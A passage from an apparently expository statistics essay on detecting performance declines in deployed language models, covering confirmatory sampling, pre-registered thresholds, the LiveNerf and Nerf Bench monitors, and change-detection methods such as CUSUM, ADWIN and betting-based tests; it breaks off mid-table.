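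When the model hasn't changed, about 18 first alarms a year lead to 0.9 false confirmations, roughly the rate of a one-day test at c = 3. The extra samples add 3,650 tasks a year, or 20% of the regular workload. These would cost about $7,300 to $11,000 at MarginLab's estimated API prices. The next table compares the average delays, assuming the confirmatory run finishes the same day.

| Design | 10-point drop | 5-point drop |
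|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks a day, c = 3 | 17 days | 90 days |
| 50 tasks a day, c = 1.96, then 200 fresh tasks | 4 days | 23 days |

Using the same 20% to run ten more tasks every day, with c = 3, would shorten the delay for the larger drop only to about 13 days. The two-stage design does better because it runs the extra tasks when there is some reason to suspect a change.

The operator should leave the scores that triggered the alarm out of the confirmatory sample, because they were selected for being unusual. When the model hasn't changed, the score on a day that triggers an alarm for a decline averages about 16 points below the baseline. Pooling that day's 50 tasks with the 200 new ones would raise the chance of a false confirmation from 5% to about 25%.

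Another approach is to raise an alarm only after several significant results. *Early Stopping Based on Repeated Significance* (2024) considers tests with a fixed maximum number of looks, d, and requires significance at r of them. Counting a look as significant only if its p-value is at most αr/d keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α. At that threshold, d looks at an unchanged series produce an average of αr false positives, so at most a fraction α of unchanged series can have r or more. With 20 daily looks and α = 5%, requiring one significant result means using p ≤ 0.0025, as under Bonferroni, while requiring ten means using p ≤ 0.025 for each. The guarantee holds even if the looks use overlapping data. But waiting for ten significant days slows detection, and the number of looks must again be capped in advance.

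A fresh sample doesn't protect against every kind of false alarm. If the baseline is too high, the new scores will also look low, so the operator should remeasure the control model or, if the provider still offers it, an older version of the monitored model. A sample taken within the hour may only confirm a brief server problem, while one taken the next day may miss a real fault that has already ended. Splitting the 200 tasks between the same day and the next would help distinguish a passing fault from a lasting change, but each half would be less sensitive than the full sample.

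## What is gained by fixing the threshold in advance?

The false-alarm rates in the previous sections apply to a test chosen before the operator sees the scores. Someone who looks at the chart first can pick a baseline, a window and a set of questions that make ordinary noise look like a decline. Pre-registration prevents this because the operator publishes the test, its threshold and its rules before seeing any data.

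Choosing which weeks to compare after seeing the scores can produce an alarm even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the monitor in the running example collects eight weeks of scores from an unchanged model. The best week will beat the worst by about 7.5 points on average, but a test of two weeks chosen beforehand needs a gap of only 7.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the best week with the worst therefore gives a "significant" result in about half of such records. The result looks like a decline if the best week came before the worst, and like an improvement otherwise.

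Other choices have similar effects. The table assumes an unchanged model, 50 tasks a day and tests at the 5% level.

| Choice made after seeing the scores | Effect |
|---|---|
| Window: the most extreme 7 days of a 30-day month | About a 40% chance of a false alarm |
| Suite: the most extreme of 11 independent test suites | 43% chance |
| Direction: a one-sided test on whichever side the score fell | 10% chance |
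| Exclusions: leaving out the best day of a week | Lowers the weekly pass rate by 1.6 points on average |
| End date: stopping at the first significant result, with up to 20 looks at all the data so far | 25% chance |

The suite row is realistic, since Cummins-Mburu and colleagues divided GardenBench into 11 suites. With 16 models, readers can choose from 176 model-suite pairs, and about nine of them would pass a 5% test by chance.

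An analyst can make this mistake in good faith, even when running only one test. An analyst who tests the last week because it shows a dip would have run a different test if the dip had appeared in another suite. The 5% rate covers only the test the analyst ran, not the ones they would have run if the charts had looked different.

Selection also happens when many people test the same model. In the spring of 2026, users on X, GitHub and Reddit exchanged anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed in Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). If 100 people each ran one fair comparison on an unchanged model, about five would get a significant result at the 5% level, and those five would have the most reason to post it. The users were right that Claude Code had become worse that spring, but the comparisons they posted were weaker evidence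 than they looked.

A critic named Calcraft disputed a claim from the benchmark BridgeBench that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed". BlockPort's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized* (2026) treats the dispute as part of a wider argument about how benchmark methods and product defaults affect what people observe. If an operator publishes its comparison method before collecting the scores, critics can still dispute the method, but they can check that the scores didn't influence it.

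### What a usable plan contains

Clinical researchers have the most experience with such plans. *What Must Be Pre-specified*, a chapter of a clinical-trials textbook, does not count a plan as pre-specified if it is vague or if the researchers finished it after the data were available, even if they were sincere. The chapter's evidence for timing includes the document's timestamp and records of who had access to the data. Before collecting the first score, a monitor's operator can provide much of this evidence by posting the plan in a public code repository, which dates every change.

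Another chapter, *What Must Be Locked, and When?*, lists what a trial's statistical plan must specify, including the order of the tests, exact definitions of the outcomes, how to handle missing data, and the rules for changing the trial as it runs. The next table applies the same idea to the running example over 26 weeks.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 a day, drawn at random from a named pool, one attempt each |
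| Baseline | The first 4 weeks, or 1,400 tasks |
| Windows | The next 22 calendar weeks, each tested once |
| Direction | Declines only |
| Threshold | 2.84 standard errors, or 8.4 points |
| Missing scores | Rerun within 24 hours; no test in a week with fewer than 300 scores |
| Harness | One fixed version; a forced change starts a new baseline |
| After an alarm | 200 fresh tasks the next day |
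| End | After week 26, whatever the results |

The threshold follows from the other entries in the plan. Dividing a 5% risk of any false alarm among 22 tests leaves 0.23% for each, which gives c = 2.84 for a one-sided test. The difference between a week and the baseline has a standard error of 2.96 points, so an alarm requires a drop of at least 8.4 points. Writing the plan also shows that it has 80% power only for a drop of about 11 points that lasts the whole week. If that is too insensitive, the operator can still change the plan freely because there are no scores yet.

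The entry for missing scores can by itself determine whether there is an alarm. Suppose 5 of the 50 tasks time out every day for a week, and the model passes 56% of the rest. If the operator excludes the timeouts, the pass rate stays at 56%. If the operator counts them as failures, it falls to 50.4%, a drop of 5.6 points, which exceeds the 5.2-point weekly threshold from the second section. Either treatment is defensible, since a timeout is a real failure for the user but may have nothing to do with the model. An operator who picks one after seeing both figures is therefore also choosing whether to raise an alarm.

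A change of harness also needs a rule. Starting a new baseline interrupts the monitoring, but it is cleaner than correcting later scores for the difference between the old and new versions. The operator could estimate that difference by running both versions side by side for a week, but with 350 tasks on each, the estimate would have a standard error of 3.7 points, which would carry over into every later comparison.

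### LiveNerf

LiveNerf, an open-source monitor, used a pre-registered threshold on Claude Opus 5.5. NinjaHawk (2026) describes the design and first results in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*. Data collection began on 24 September 2026, about two and a half days after the model's launch.

The first step was to find questions that could reveal a small change. NinjaHawk gave the model 2,336 questions, four times each, from competition mathematics, including the American AIME contest, and from two sets of difficult exam questions, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt, and it answered about 97% of the questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. NinjaHawk kept 78 questions with mixed results as a frozen panel.

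The selection makes the panel cheap to run and very sensitive. Running its 78 questions costs about 3% as much as running all 2,336. A 6.6-point fall on the panel equals about five questions, which would lower accuracy on the full set by only 0.2 points if no other answers changed. Because of the selection, a drop on the panel greatly overstates the drop on ordinary questions.

Every day LiveNerf runs the panel and 12 control questions through a fixed version of Claude Code, with fixed prompts, settings and grading. The first ten days form the baseline. Later days form disjoint ten-day windows, and a window counts as a change only if it differs from the baseline at the 99% confidence level (c = 2.58). NinjaHawk publishes the raw logs and any deviations from the procedure.

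The baseline comes from new runs rather than from the screening, which avoids a selection error. Because the screening makes only four attempts at each question, a question that the model solves 90% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of giving mixed results. Such a question enters the panel with at least one failure, and the model then does better on it on average. If the screening scores were the baseline, this would look like an improvement.

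By 27 October, LiveNerf had run for 34 days in a row and completed two comparison windows.

| Period | Typical answer length (median tokens) | Pass rate | Gap from baseline | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (days 1–10) | 588 | 58.4% | – | – |
| First comparison (days 11–20) | 606 | 59.2% | +0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Second comparison (days 21–30) | 594 | 57.1% | −1.5 points | 1.8 points |

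Neither change came near the threshold, which was about 4.6 points (2.58 × 1.8). Both were smaller than one standard error.

The standard error of 1.8 points is smaller than the coin-toss formula would give, as we would expect on a frozen panel. If the model attempts each question once a day, a window holds 780 answers, and the formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference between two windows of independent draws. A standard error of 1.8 points implies only about half that variance, so the model passes some questions far more often than others, even though all of them were selected for mixed results.

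NinjaHawk puts the minimum detectable effect at about 6.6 points per window. With a standard error of 1.8 points, a drop of 6.2 points would be enough for 80% power, so the published figure is slightly conservative. A lasting drop of 6.6 points would have about an 86% chance of triggering the alarm.

### Known changes as a test of the monitor

A positive control is a change that the operator makes on purpose to see whether the monitor detects it. NinjaHawk tried three. Two lowered the model's reasoning effort from high to medium or low, and one replaced Opus 5.5 with the earlier Opus 5. Lowering effort is a realistic test because Anthropic told Axios that it had adjusted Claude's default reasoning level that spring.

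| Known change | Accuracy, with standard error | Change in standard errors | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −1.1 | −26% |
| Low effort | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −1.8 | −62% |
| Opus 5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | −0.6 | about −23% |

On accuracy, none of the three reached the registered threshold, or even the conventional 1.96. But their standard errors were 2.2 to 3.5 times the 1.8 points for a full window, about what one or two runs of the panel would give instead of the ten in a window, so this result is less damning than it looks.

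If the measured drops are close to the true ones, a full window would detect low effort about 98% of the time, medium effort about 40% of the time and the switch to Opus 5 about a third of the time. These estimates are rough because the measured drops are very uncertain. NinjaHawk does not claim that the daily windows are large enough to detect such a swap. Running each altered version for a full ten days would test this directly, but it would double the workload during that time.

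Output length differed much more clearly between the versions, and it was stable in the daily series, where the median was 3% above the baseline in one window and 1% above it in the other. If all requests had been switched to medium effort, the median would probably have fallen by about a quarter, but a switch affecting one request in ten would hardly move it. A model can also give shorter answers that are just as good, so output length works best as a warning sign, not as a measure of quality. An operator who wants to use it for alarms can register a threshold before the next series.

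### What two quiet windows show

A null result is stronger evidence against a large drop than a small one. The 1.5-point fall in days 21–30 is about 39 times as likely if nothing changed as it would be after a lasting drop of 6.6 points, so it is strong evidence against a drop that large on these questions. But it is halfway between no change and a drop of 3 points, so it is equally likely under both and can't help distinguish them. Spotify's *Core Experimentation*, a guide to product experiments, warns that a test without enough data gives ambiguous null results for this reason.

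Several kinds of decline could escape the design altogether:

- A 20-point fault that lasted two days would lower a ten-day average by 4 points, which is below the threshold.
- A steady decline of 0.1 points a day would produce a gap of only 2 points by the second comparison window.
- Any change in the first two and a half days after launch would be part of the baseline.

Using a fixed version of Claude Code limits the result further. It keeps harness changes from affecting the scores, so an alarm would point to the provider's servers, but it also misses faults introduced in later releases. MarginLab's tracker can detect those faults because it always runs the newest release. LiveNerf's questions also do not test coding agents or long conversations. NinjaHawk appropriately concludes only that there was no detectable lasting change in accuracy on this panel, and adds that people who report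 problems are not necessarily imagining them.

### Faulty questions and extra days

An audit of 80 questions, two of which NinjaHawk later excluded, found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. Much of this is due to the selection method. Questions were chosen for the panel because they produced mixed results, and a capable model often gets mixed results when a question has a wrong key or two reasonable answers.

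Wrong answer keys don't cause false alarms by themselves, because the key is equally wrong in both periods. But like the dead questions in SWE-Bench Pro, they can make the monitor slightly less sensitive.

NinjaHawk documented the faults but kept the panel unchanged, and used a separate analysis to check how much the doubtful questions matter. Keeping the panel was right once data collection had started, because the results could have influenced which questions were removed. By chance alone, a typical question's pass rate would differ by about 16 points between two ten-day windows. An analyst who dropped the ten doubtful questions that had improved most could therefore move the last window's result from −1.5 points to about −4.4, most of the way to an alarm. It is better to audit the questions between the screening and the first day of the baseline, when nobody can know which removals would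 favour which conclusion.

NinjaHawk also extended the series from 30 days to 45, after both comparison windows had ended without an alarm. The third full window slightly raises the chance of at least one false alarm, from about 2% to 3%. An extension after a near miss would be harder to defend, because NinjaHawk could be suspected of waiting for a better result, but neither earlier result was close enough to the threshold to raise that suspicion.

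Forty-five days also leave five days over after the third comparison window. If the operator tested those five days alone, only a gap of about 5.7 points or more would raise an alarm. If the operator waited for five more days, they would have to extend the series again. A plan can avoid both problems by allowing extensions only in whole windows, up to a stated maximum.

### Nerf Bench and consecutive breaches

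Nerf Bench uses a simpler fixed rule. A score counts as a breach if it is below 90% or above 110% of the model's performance at launch, and two breaches in a row raise an alarm. The rule is easy to check by hand, and nobody can adjust it after seeing the scores. But the band isn't adjusted for noise, so the false-alarm rate depends on the number of tasks and on how well the model did at launch.

The next table counts only breaches below the band. It assumes that every test uses fresh tasks and that the launch performance is known exactly.

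| Launch pass rate | Tasks per test | Average tests to a false alarm | Average tests to detect a 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 14 | 2 |
| 56% | 50 | 22 | 3 |
| 56% | 200 | 400 | 2 |
| 90% | 50 | 1,700 | 5 |

With one test a day, the same rule would raise a false alarm every two weeks for a weak model and less than once in four years for a strong one. Operators and readers can't tell from "90% to 110%" which false alarm rate applies. The test by Kübler and colleagues avoids this problem because its limit depends on how many answers flip between runs.

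The requirement for two breaches in a row is the more useful part of the rule. It prevents a fault that affects a single day from triggering an alarm, and it makes chance alarms rarer. If days are independent and a low score has a 5% chance each day, two in a row have a 0.25% chance. Suppose the operator accepts a false alarm about once in 370 days and tests only for declines. A one-day test then needs a threshold of 2.78 standard errors and takes about 11 days on average to detect a 10-point drop. Requiring two consecutive breaches lowers the threshold to 1.61 standard errors and the average delay to about 8 days.

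In the running example, this would mean raising an alarm after two consecutive days below 44.7%, which is as easy to check by hand as Nerf Bench's rule. But it ignores how far a score falls below the threshold. A day at 20% followed by a day at 46% would raise no alarm, although the two together are overwhelming evidence of a fault. The calculation also assumes that days are independent. If an overloaded server lowers scores for two days running, consecutive breaches will be more common than calculated.

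### When the fixed rule is a bad one

A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one. Nerf Bench's fixed band would be just as uneven if its operator had registered it years ago. A badly chosen rule may do more harm once it is public, because the operator can't correct it without seeming to change the result.

The remedy is to try the rule on data in which nothing has changed, such as the ten identical runs that Arnob described. An operator can also use the baseline days:

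1. Shuffle the days and split them into a pretend baseline and a pretend later window.
2. Apply the rule and note whether it raises an alarm.
3. Repeat many times. The share of alarms estimates the false-alarm rate.
4. Change some passes to failures at random in the later window, for example enough for a 10-point drop, and repeat the process to estimate the power.

Ten baseline days allow 126 splits into two groups of five, which is enough to reveal a badly wrong threshold but not to measure a rate of 1%. Shuffling individual days also destroys any tendency for bad days to follow each other, so the operator should shuffle blocks of several days if the record is long enough.

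Fixing a threshold in advance also doesn't correct for repeated looks. LiveNerf's 1% risk of a false alarm per window is modest for two or three windows, but a year would contain 35 windows after the baseline, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be roughly 30%. If the operator also registers the number of looks in advance, the threshold can allow for it. Keeping the total risk at 5% over 35 windows requires c = 3.19. With LiveNerf's standard error, this raises the gap needed for an alarm from 4.6 to 5.7 points and the drop detectable with 80% power from 6.2 to 7.3 points.

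Some statisticians would rather drop the correction for repeated looks. In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, the biostatistician Harrell objects that a conventional error rate depends on how many looks the researcher intended. He prefers to calculate the probability that a claim is true, which depends on the data and needs no adjustment for the number of looks, and he argues that researchers should be able to extend a promising but inconclusive trial easily. However, the calculation needs a prior, the probability of a change before anyone sees the data, and people who disagree about whether companies degrade their models will choose very different priors. An analyst could also still report only the suite with the worst results. Anyone running a Bayesian monitor therefore has as much reason as someone using a conventional test to publish the prior, questions and exclusions in advance.

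The operator may need to change the plan if, for example, the provider withdraws the model or the grader turns out to have a bug. The operator can then publish a dated amendment that states the reason and applies only to scores collected afterwards, and report earlier scores under the old rule. This lets readers see which results came before the change and judge whether the operator made it to rescue a failing claim. Unplanned analyses can still be useful if the operator labels them as exploratory, as trial protocols do, and tests any findings on new data.

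## Do methods built for continuous monitoring detect changes sooner?

A one-day test uses only that day's scores, and a rolling window discards scores once they reach a certain age. Since the 1950s, statisticians have designed tests that accumulate evidence from day to day. At equal false-alarm rates, these tests detect a drop about as quickly as the best window for a drop of that size. Their main advantage is that they lose less time than a window does when the drop is larger or smaller than the operator expected.

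### Four classical rules

Shewhart's chart, the oldest of these rules, uses each batch of scores on its own. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting "information loss", but also shows that the chart maximises the chance of an alarm at the moment of the change. On the first day of a 10-point drop, the one-day test with c = 3 has a 6% chance of an alarm, which is small but higher than for rules that combine evidence over time.

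S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) in 1959. Each day the operator mixes the new score x_t with the previous average:

A_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)A_{t−1}

With λ = 1/3, the newest day has a weight of 33%, the day before it 22%, the day before that 15%, and so on. This average is as noisy as a 5-day window, but it responds faster at first. Three days after a 10-point drop, it has fallen by 7.0 points on average, compared with 6.0 for the window, which catches up on the fourth day.

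E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model has declined, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. The operator adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running sum after every result and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log-likelihood ratio of result t)

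If the operator wants to detect a drop in the pass rate from 56% to 46%, each pass adds ln(0.46/0.56) = −0.197 to the sum, and each failure adds ln(0.54/0.44) = +0.205. The table shows the sum for six results.

| Result | Added | Sum S_t |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | −0.197 | 0 |
| Fail | +0.205 | 0.205 |
| Fail | +0.205 | 0.410 |
| Pass | −0.197 | 0.213 |
| Fail | +0.205 | 0.418 |
| Fail | +0.205 | 0.622 |

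While the model is unchanged, passes outnumber failures and the sum keeps returning to zero. After the drop, the sum tends to rise. An alarm threshold of about 6.4 gives an average run length of 740 days, and the sum after these six results is far below it.

An operator who updates the sum once a day can count passes instead. With 50 tasks a day, the operator adds 25.5 minus the day's passes to the sum, resets the sum to zero if it is negative, and raises an alarm when it exceeds about 12. The value 25.5 is halfway between the 28 passes expected before the drop and the 23 expected after it. With 29, 24, 26, 21, 22 and 20 passes on six days, the sum is 0, 1.5, 1, 5.5, 9 and 14.5, so the alarm comes on the sixth day. The one-day test with c = 3 would not have raised an alarm on any of these days, because it requires 17 passes or fewer. The sum was last at zero on the first day, so the best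 estimate is that the drop began on the second.

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which comes from papers by Shiryaev in 1963 and Roberts in 1966, adds up the evidence for every possible starting date, whereas CUSUM uses only the most likely one:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × likelihood ratio of result t

When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio averages 1, so R_t grows by an average of 1 at each update. A monitor that updates daily and raises an alarm when R_t reaches 740 therefore has an average run length of at least 740 days.

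*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) cites earlier work in which CUSUM detected changes sooner if they occurred at the start of monitoring, and Shiryaev–Roberts did so if they occurred long afterwards. An operator who expects quality to stay stable for months might therefore slightly prefer Shiryaev–Roberts, but CUSUM is easier to calculate and explain.

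### What the theory proves

How quickly any rule can detect a change depends on how different the scores are before and after it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures this difference as the average log-likelihood ratio per result after the change. For a pass rate that changes from p₀ to p₁, it is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

A drop from 56% to 46% gives D = 0.0201 per task, or about 1.0 per day of 50 tasks. A 4-point drop gives only 0.16 per day.

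Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged rules by their worst-case delay: the average delay when both the date of the change and the scores before it are as unfavourable as possible. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, give his result in full. For long average run lengths, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below

ln(average run length) / D

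and CUSUM comes close to this limit.

In Lorden's proof, CUSUM is treated as a series of separate tests, one starting at every observation. If each test has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to the first false alarm from any of them is at least 1/α observations. Setting the threshold on the log-likelihood ratio to ln(1/α) keeps each test's probability at or below α. With daily updates, an average of at least 740 days to the first false alarm requires a threshold of ln 740 ≈ 6.6 by this method.

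This guarantee is cautious. At a threshold of 6.6, the actual average run length is about 3,800 days, and the average delay for a 10-point drop is 7.2 days. A threshold of about 5.0 is enough for an average run length of 740 days and shortens the delay to 5.5 days. Lorden's formula gives a delay of 6.6 days for the same case, which is longer than the actual delay because the formula becomes accurate only for very long average run lengths.

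Moustakides (1986) strengthened Lorden's result in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal, meaning that no other rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. The proof assumes independent results, a lasting change, and known distributions before and after the change. All three assumptions may be false for a deployed model.

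Lorden's criterion is also pessimistic, because the scores just before a change are rarely the worst possible. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* instead averages the delay over the earlier scores and derives an almost optimal rule, a variant of Shiryaev–Roberts. CUSUM is also close to optimal by this criterion when false alarms are rare.

### CUSUM and windows at equal false-alarm rates

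David Siegmund's approximation from 1985 gives CUSUM's average run length and its average delay from the same formula. Suppose the operator measures the sum in daily standard errors, of 7.0 points each, and raises an alarm at h. If the sum changes by Δ a day on average before any reset to zero, the average time to an alarm is

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²) days, where b = h + 1.166

For a CUSUM tuned to a 10-point drop, Δ is −0.71 before the drop and +0.71 after it. Setting h = 3.49 gives an average run length of 740 days and an average delay of 5.5 days. If the pass rate falls by only 4 points, Δ is −0.14, so the sum still tends to return to zero and an alarm also requires a chance run of poor results. The average delay rises to about 35 days.

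The next table compares the approximate average delays, in days, of CUSUM and window tests. All the tests detect only declines and have an average run length of about 740 days, which the one-day test reaches at c = 3.

| Monitor | 20-point drop | 10-point drop | 4-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day test, c = 3 | 2.3 | 17 | 130 |
| 5-day window, c = 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 39 |
| CUSUM tuned to 10 points | 2.2 | 5.5 | 35 |
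| 7-day window, c = 2.8 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 31 |
| CUSUM tuned to 8 points | 2.5 | 5.7 | 30 |
| 30-day window, c = 2.4 | 5 | 9.5 | 23 |
| CUSUM tuned to 4 points | 3.4 | 7 | 24 |

A window whose length suits the size of the drop is nearly as fast as CUSUM. The 5-day window detects a 10-point drop in 5.6 days, and the 30-day window detects a 4-point drop in 23 days. The gap between them is larger when the drop is not the expected size. If an operator prepares for a 4-point drop and the pass rate falls by 10 points, CUSUM takes 7 days to detect it and the 30-day window takes 9.5. CUSUM is also sensitive to tuning. It takes 11 days longer to detect a 4-point drop when tuned for a 10-point drop than when tuned for a 4-point one.

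The 30-day window's slight lead for a 4-point drop is consistent with the optimality proof. The CUSUM delays are calculated for the worst case, in which the sum is at zero when the drop begins, while the window delays are calculated for ordinary earlier scores. The sum is often somewhat above zero by chance, which shortens CUSUM's average delay by about half a day when the 10-point version faces a 10-point drop and by about three days when the 4-point version faces a 4-point drop.

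The comparison is fair only because the false-alarm rates match. A 7-day window with c = 1.96 would detect a 10-point drop in about 4 days, faster than any CUSUM in the table, but would raise a false alarm about every 90 days. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, an ICLR workshop paper, warns that researchers often evaluate detectors on artificial changes and overlook false alarms during continuous monitoring.

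A single demonstration can be just as misleading. Xie, Zou and colleagues show a simulated series whose mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the shift 60 observations later, while a threshold of 1 causes a false alarm at observation 112. Siegmund's approximation gives an average delay of about 250 observations at a threshold of 2, so the delay of 60 was lucky.

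Some sequential methods also reduce the number of tasks. The survey describes a version of Shiryaev's rule that skips observations when there is little sign of a change. With normally distributed data, its detection delay stayed within 10% of the full version's even when it skipped more than half of the observations. An operator could run fewer tasks while the scores look normal and more when they begin to fall.

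### When the size of the drop is unknown

A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test tries every possible starting date and size of drop, and uses the combination that best fits the scores. When scores are close to normally distributed, this amounts to calculating z for every window that ends today and taking the largest. Because each window adds a chance of a false alarm, the threshold must rise to about 3.4 standard errors to give an average run length of 740 days.

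At that threshold, the average delays in the running example are roughly 2, 6 and 30 days for drops of 20, 10 and 4 points. Not knowing the size of the drop therefore adds about half a day to the delay for a 10-point drop and six days for a 4-point drop, compared with a CUSUM tuned to each size.

The GLR test usually has no simple update like CUSUM's, so the computation grows with the length of the record. Tze Leung Lai studied a window-limited version, which considers only recent starting dates, in papers published in 1995 and 1998. Xie and colleagues note in their survey that this version can be asymptotically optimal if the operator chooses the limit to suit the false-alarm rate. For an average run length of 740 days and a smallest drop of 4 points, Lorden's formula suggests a limit of at least 41 days. With only 50 scores a day, a computer can easily check a year of starting dates, so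 the limit matters mainly for systems with far more data.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, also adjusts its own window. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps adding new scores to its window and tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a set limit, it discards older scores. For parts of n₀ and n₁ results, the limit is

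√((1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2)

where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ is the maximum chance of a false cut at each check.

ADWIN needs no separate baseline or fixed window length, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. But the guarantee makes it slow to detect changes. With δ = 5% and 28 days of earlier scores, the expected gap after a 10-point drop takes about three weeks to reach the limit. After a 4-point drop, the expected gap doesn't reach the limit before scores from after the drop make up most of the record. The actual false-alarm rate is far below 5%, so an operator could use a larger δ and measure the resulting rate on an unchanged model.

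After ADWIN cuts older results from its window, it treats the lower pass rate as normal, as a rolling baseline eventually does, so the operator must record the cut as an alarm. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) proves that no single fixed threshold is best in all situations.

### Estimated baselines, correlated days and intermittent faults

CUSUM adds up small differences from the baseline, so it also adds up any error in the baseline. Suppose the operator measures the baseline for four weeks, on 1,400 tasks, and the result is 1.3 points too high, which is one standard error. For a CUSUM tuned to 10 points, the average run length falls from 740 days to about 230. For one tuned to 4 points, it falls to about 130. If the baseline is 1.3 points too low, false alarms become rarer, but the CUSUM tuned to 10 points takes 7 days instead of 5.5 to detect a 10-point drop.

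Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, developed methods for the case where some property of the original distribution is unknown. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reversed the usual problem by fixing the required delay and minimising false alarms. In the running example, allowing 7 days instead of 5.5 to detect a 10-point drop would raise the average run length from 740 days to about 3,200, if the baseline were exact. That leaves much more room for error in the baseline.

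Ackerman and colleagues avoided a separate baseline by using Ross and Adams's change point model. It splits the whole record at every possible date and compares the scores on either side. Its threshold rises as the record grows, which keeps the chance of a new false alarm constant at each check. However, a change soon after monitoring starts is hard to detect with this method, because there are few earlier scores to compare it with.

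Correlation between days also causes more false alarms. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.2, as in an earlier example, the average run length of the 10-point CUSUM falls from 740 days to roughly 150. The operator can correct this most practically by raising the threshold, using the block shuffling from the previous section as a guide. Calculating each day's likelihood ratio given the previous scores would also work in theory, but it requires an estimate of the correlation, and four weeks of daily scores cannot reliably distinguish 0.2 from zero.

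CUSUM is slow to detect intermittent faults because the sum falls between them. Suppose a fault lowers the pass rate by 10 points on two days of every week. The CUSUM tuned to 10 points rises by an average of 0.71 standard errors on each bad day and falls by the same amount on each of the five good days, so it usually returns to zero before the next fault. Detection takes about ten weeks on average. If the fault follows a regular schedule, comparing results from the same weekdays or hours would detect it much sooner.

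A single short fault is easier to detect if it is severe. For a 20-point fault that lasts two days, the same CUSUM has about a 70% chance of raising an alarm before the fault ends, and a two-day window has about an 85% chance. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that minimising the average delay may be the wrong aim when an alarm after the fault has ended counts as a miss. An operator in that position should choose the rule most likely to raise an alarm in time.

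### A public tracker that uses a cumulative sum

AI Stupid Level applies the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, to each model's daily median scores, with separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use. Each day, a detector subtracts the score and a tolerance of 0.01 from the running mean of the scores, then adds the result to a total. For coding and reasoning, it raises an alarm when the total rises more than 0.30 above its lowest point so far. For tool use, the rise must stay above 0.50 for three daily runs in a row. A detector becomes active after ten days of scores and restarts whenever the test's configuration changes.

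If scores run from 0 to 1, a 10-point drop adds about 0.09 to the expected total on the first day and less on later days, because the running mean falls too. The total passes the 0.30 threshold on day 4 if the drop follows 60 days of stable scores, or on day 5 if it follows ten. A 4-point drop takes about 12 days to pass the threshold after 60 stable days. After ten stable days, the running mean falls so quickly that the expected total never reaches the threshold. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence against a small decline that began soon after a restart.

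The false-alarm rate depends strongly on how noisy the daily medians are. With a standard deviation of 7 points, as in the running example, a detector with these coding and reasoning settings would raise a false alarm about every 50 days. With 4 points it would raise one about every 570 days, and with 3 points about every 20 years. AI Stupid Level chose the settings by trying different values on past scores, which takes the actual noise into account. This works well if the models were stable during that period, but real declines in the record could make the settings too insensitive.

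To catch sudden failures, the tracker also runs two short tasks every hour, with two attempts at each. It compares the results of the last 6 and 24 hours with the previous week and raises an alarm for a fall of at least 12 points with p < 0.01. AI Stupid Level inserted 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50 into past data, and the hourly test detected all of them, with a median delay of four hours. This shows that the test can detect a collapse, but it doesn't show how well the test detects a fall of 15 or 20 points.

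## Can a monitor be checked at any time without losing its error guarantee?

The thresholds in the previous section control how often false alarms occur, so a monitor that runs long enough will still raise one. Some newer tests, called anytime-valid tests, limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the operator checks after every task and has no planned end date. Most measure evidence by how much a gambler would have won by betting that the model has changed.

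### A bet against "nothing has changed"

Suppose a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each task that the model will fail it. Before seeing the result, the gambler chooses a stake λ. The result x, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(0.56 − x)

With λ = 0.4, a failure multiplies the wealth by 1.224 and a pass by 0.824. If the model still passes 56% of tasks, the average multiplier is 0.56 × 0.824 + 0.44 × 1.224 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If the pass rate has fallen to 46%, the average multiplier is 1.04, so the gambler's expected wealth grows by 4% with each task.

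The wealth starts at 1, rises to 1.22 after one failure and 1.50 after a second, falls to 1.23 after a pass, and rises to 1.51 after a third failure. The next table shows the same bet over five days of 50 tasks.

| Day | Passes | Day's multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.84 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 27 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
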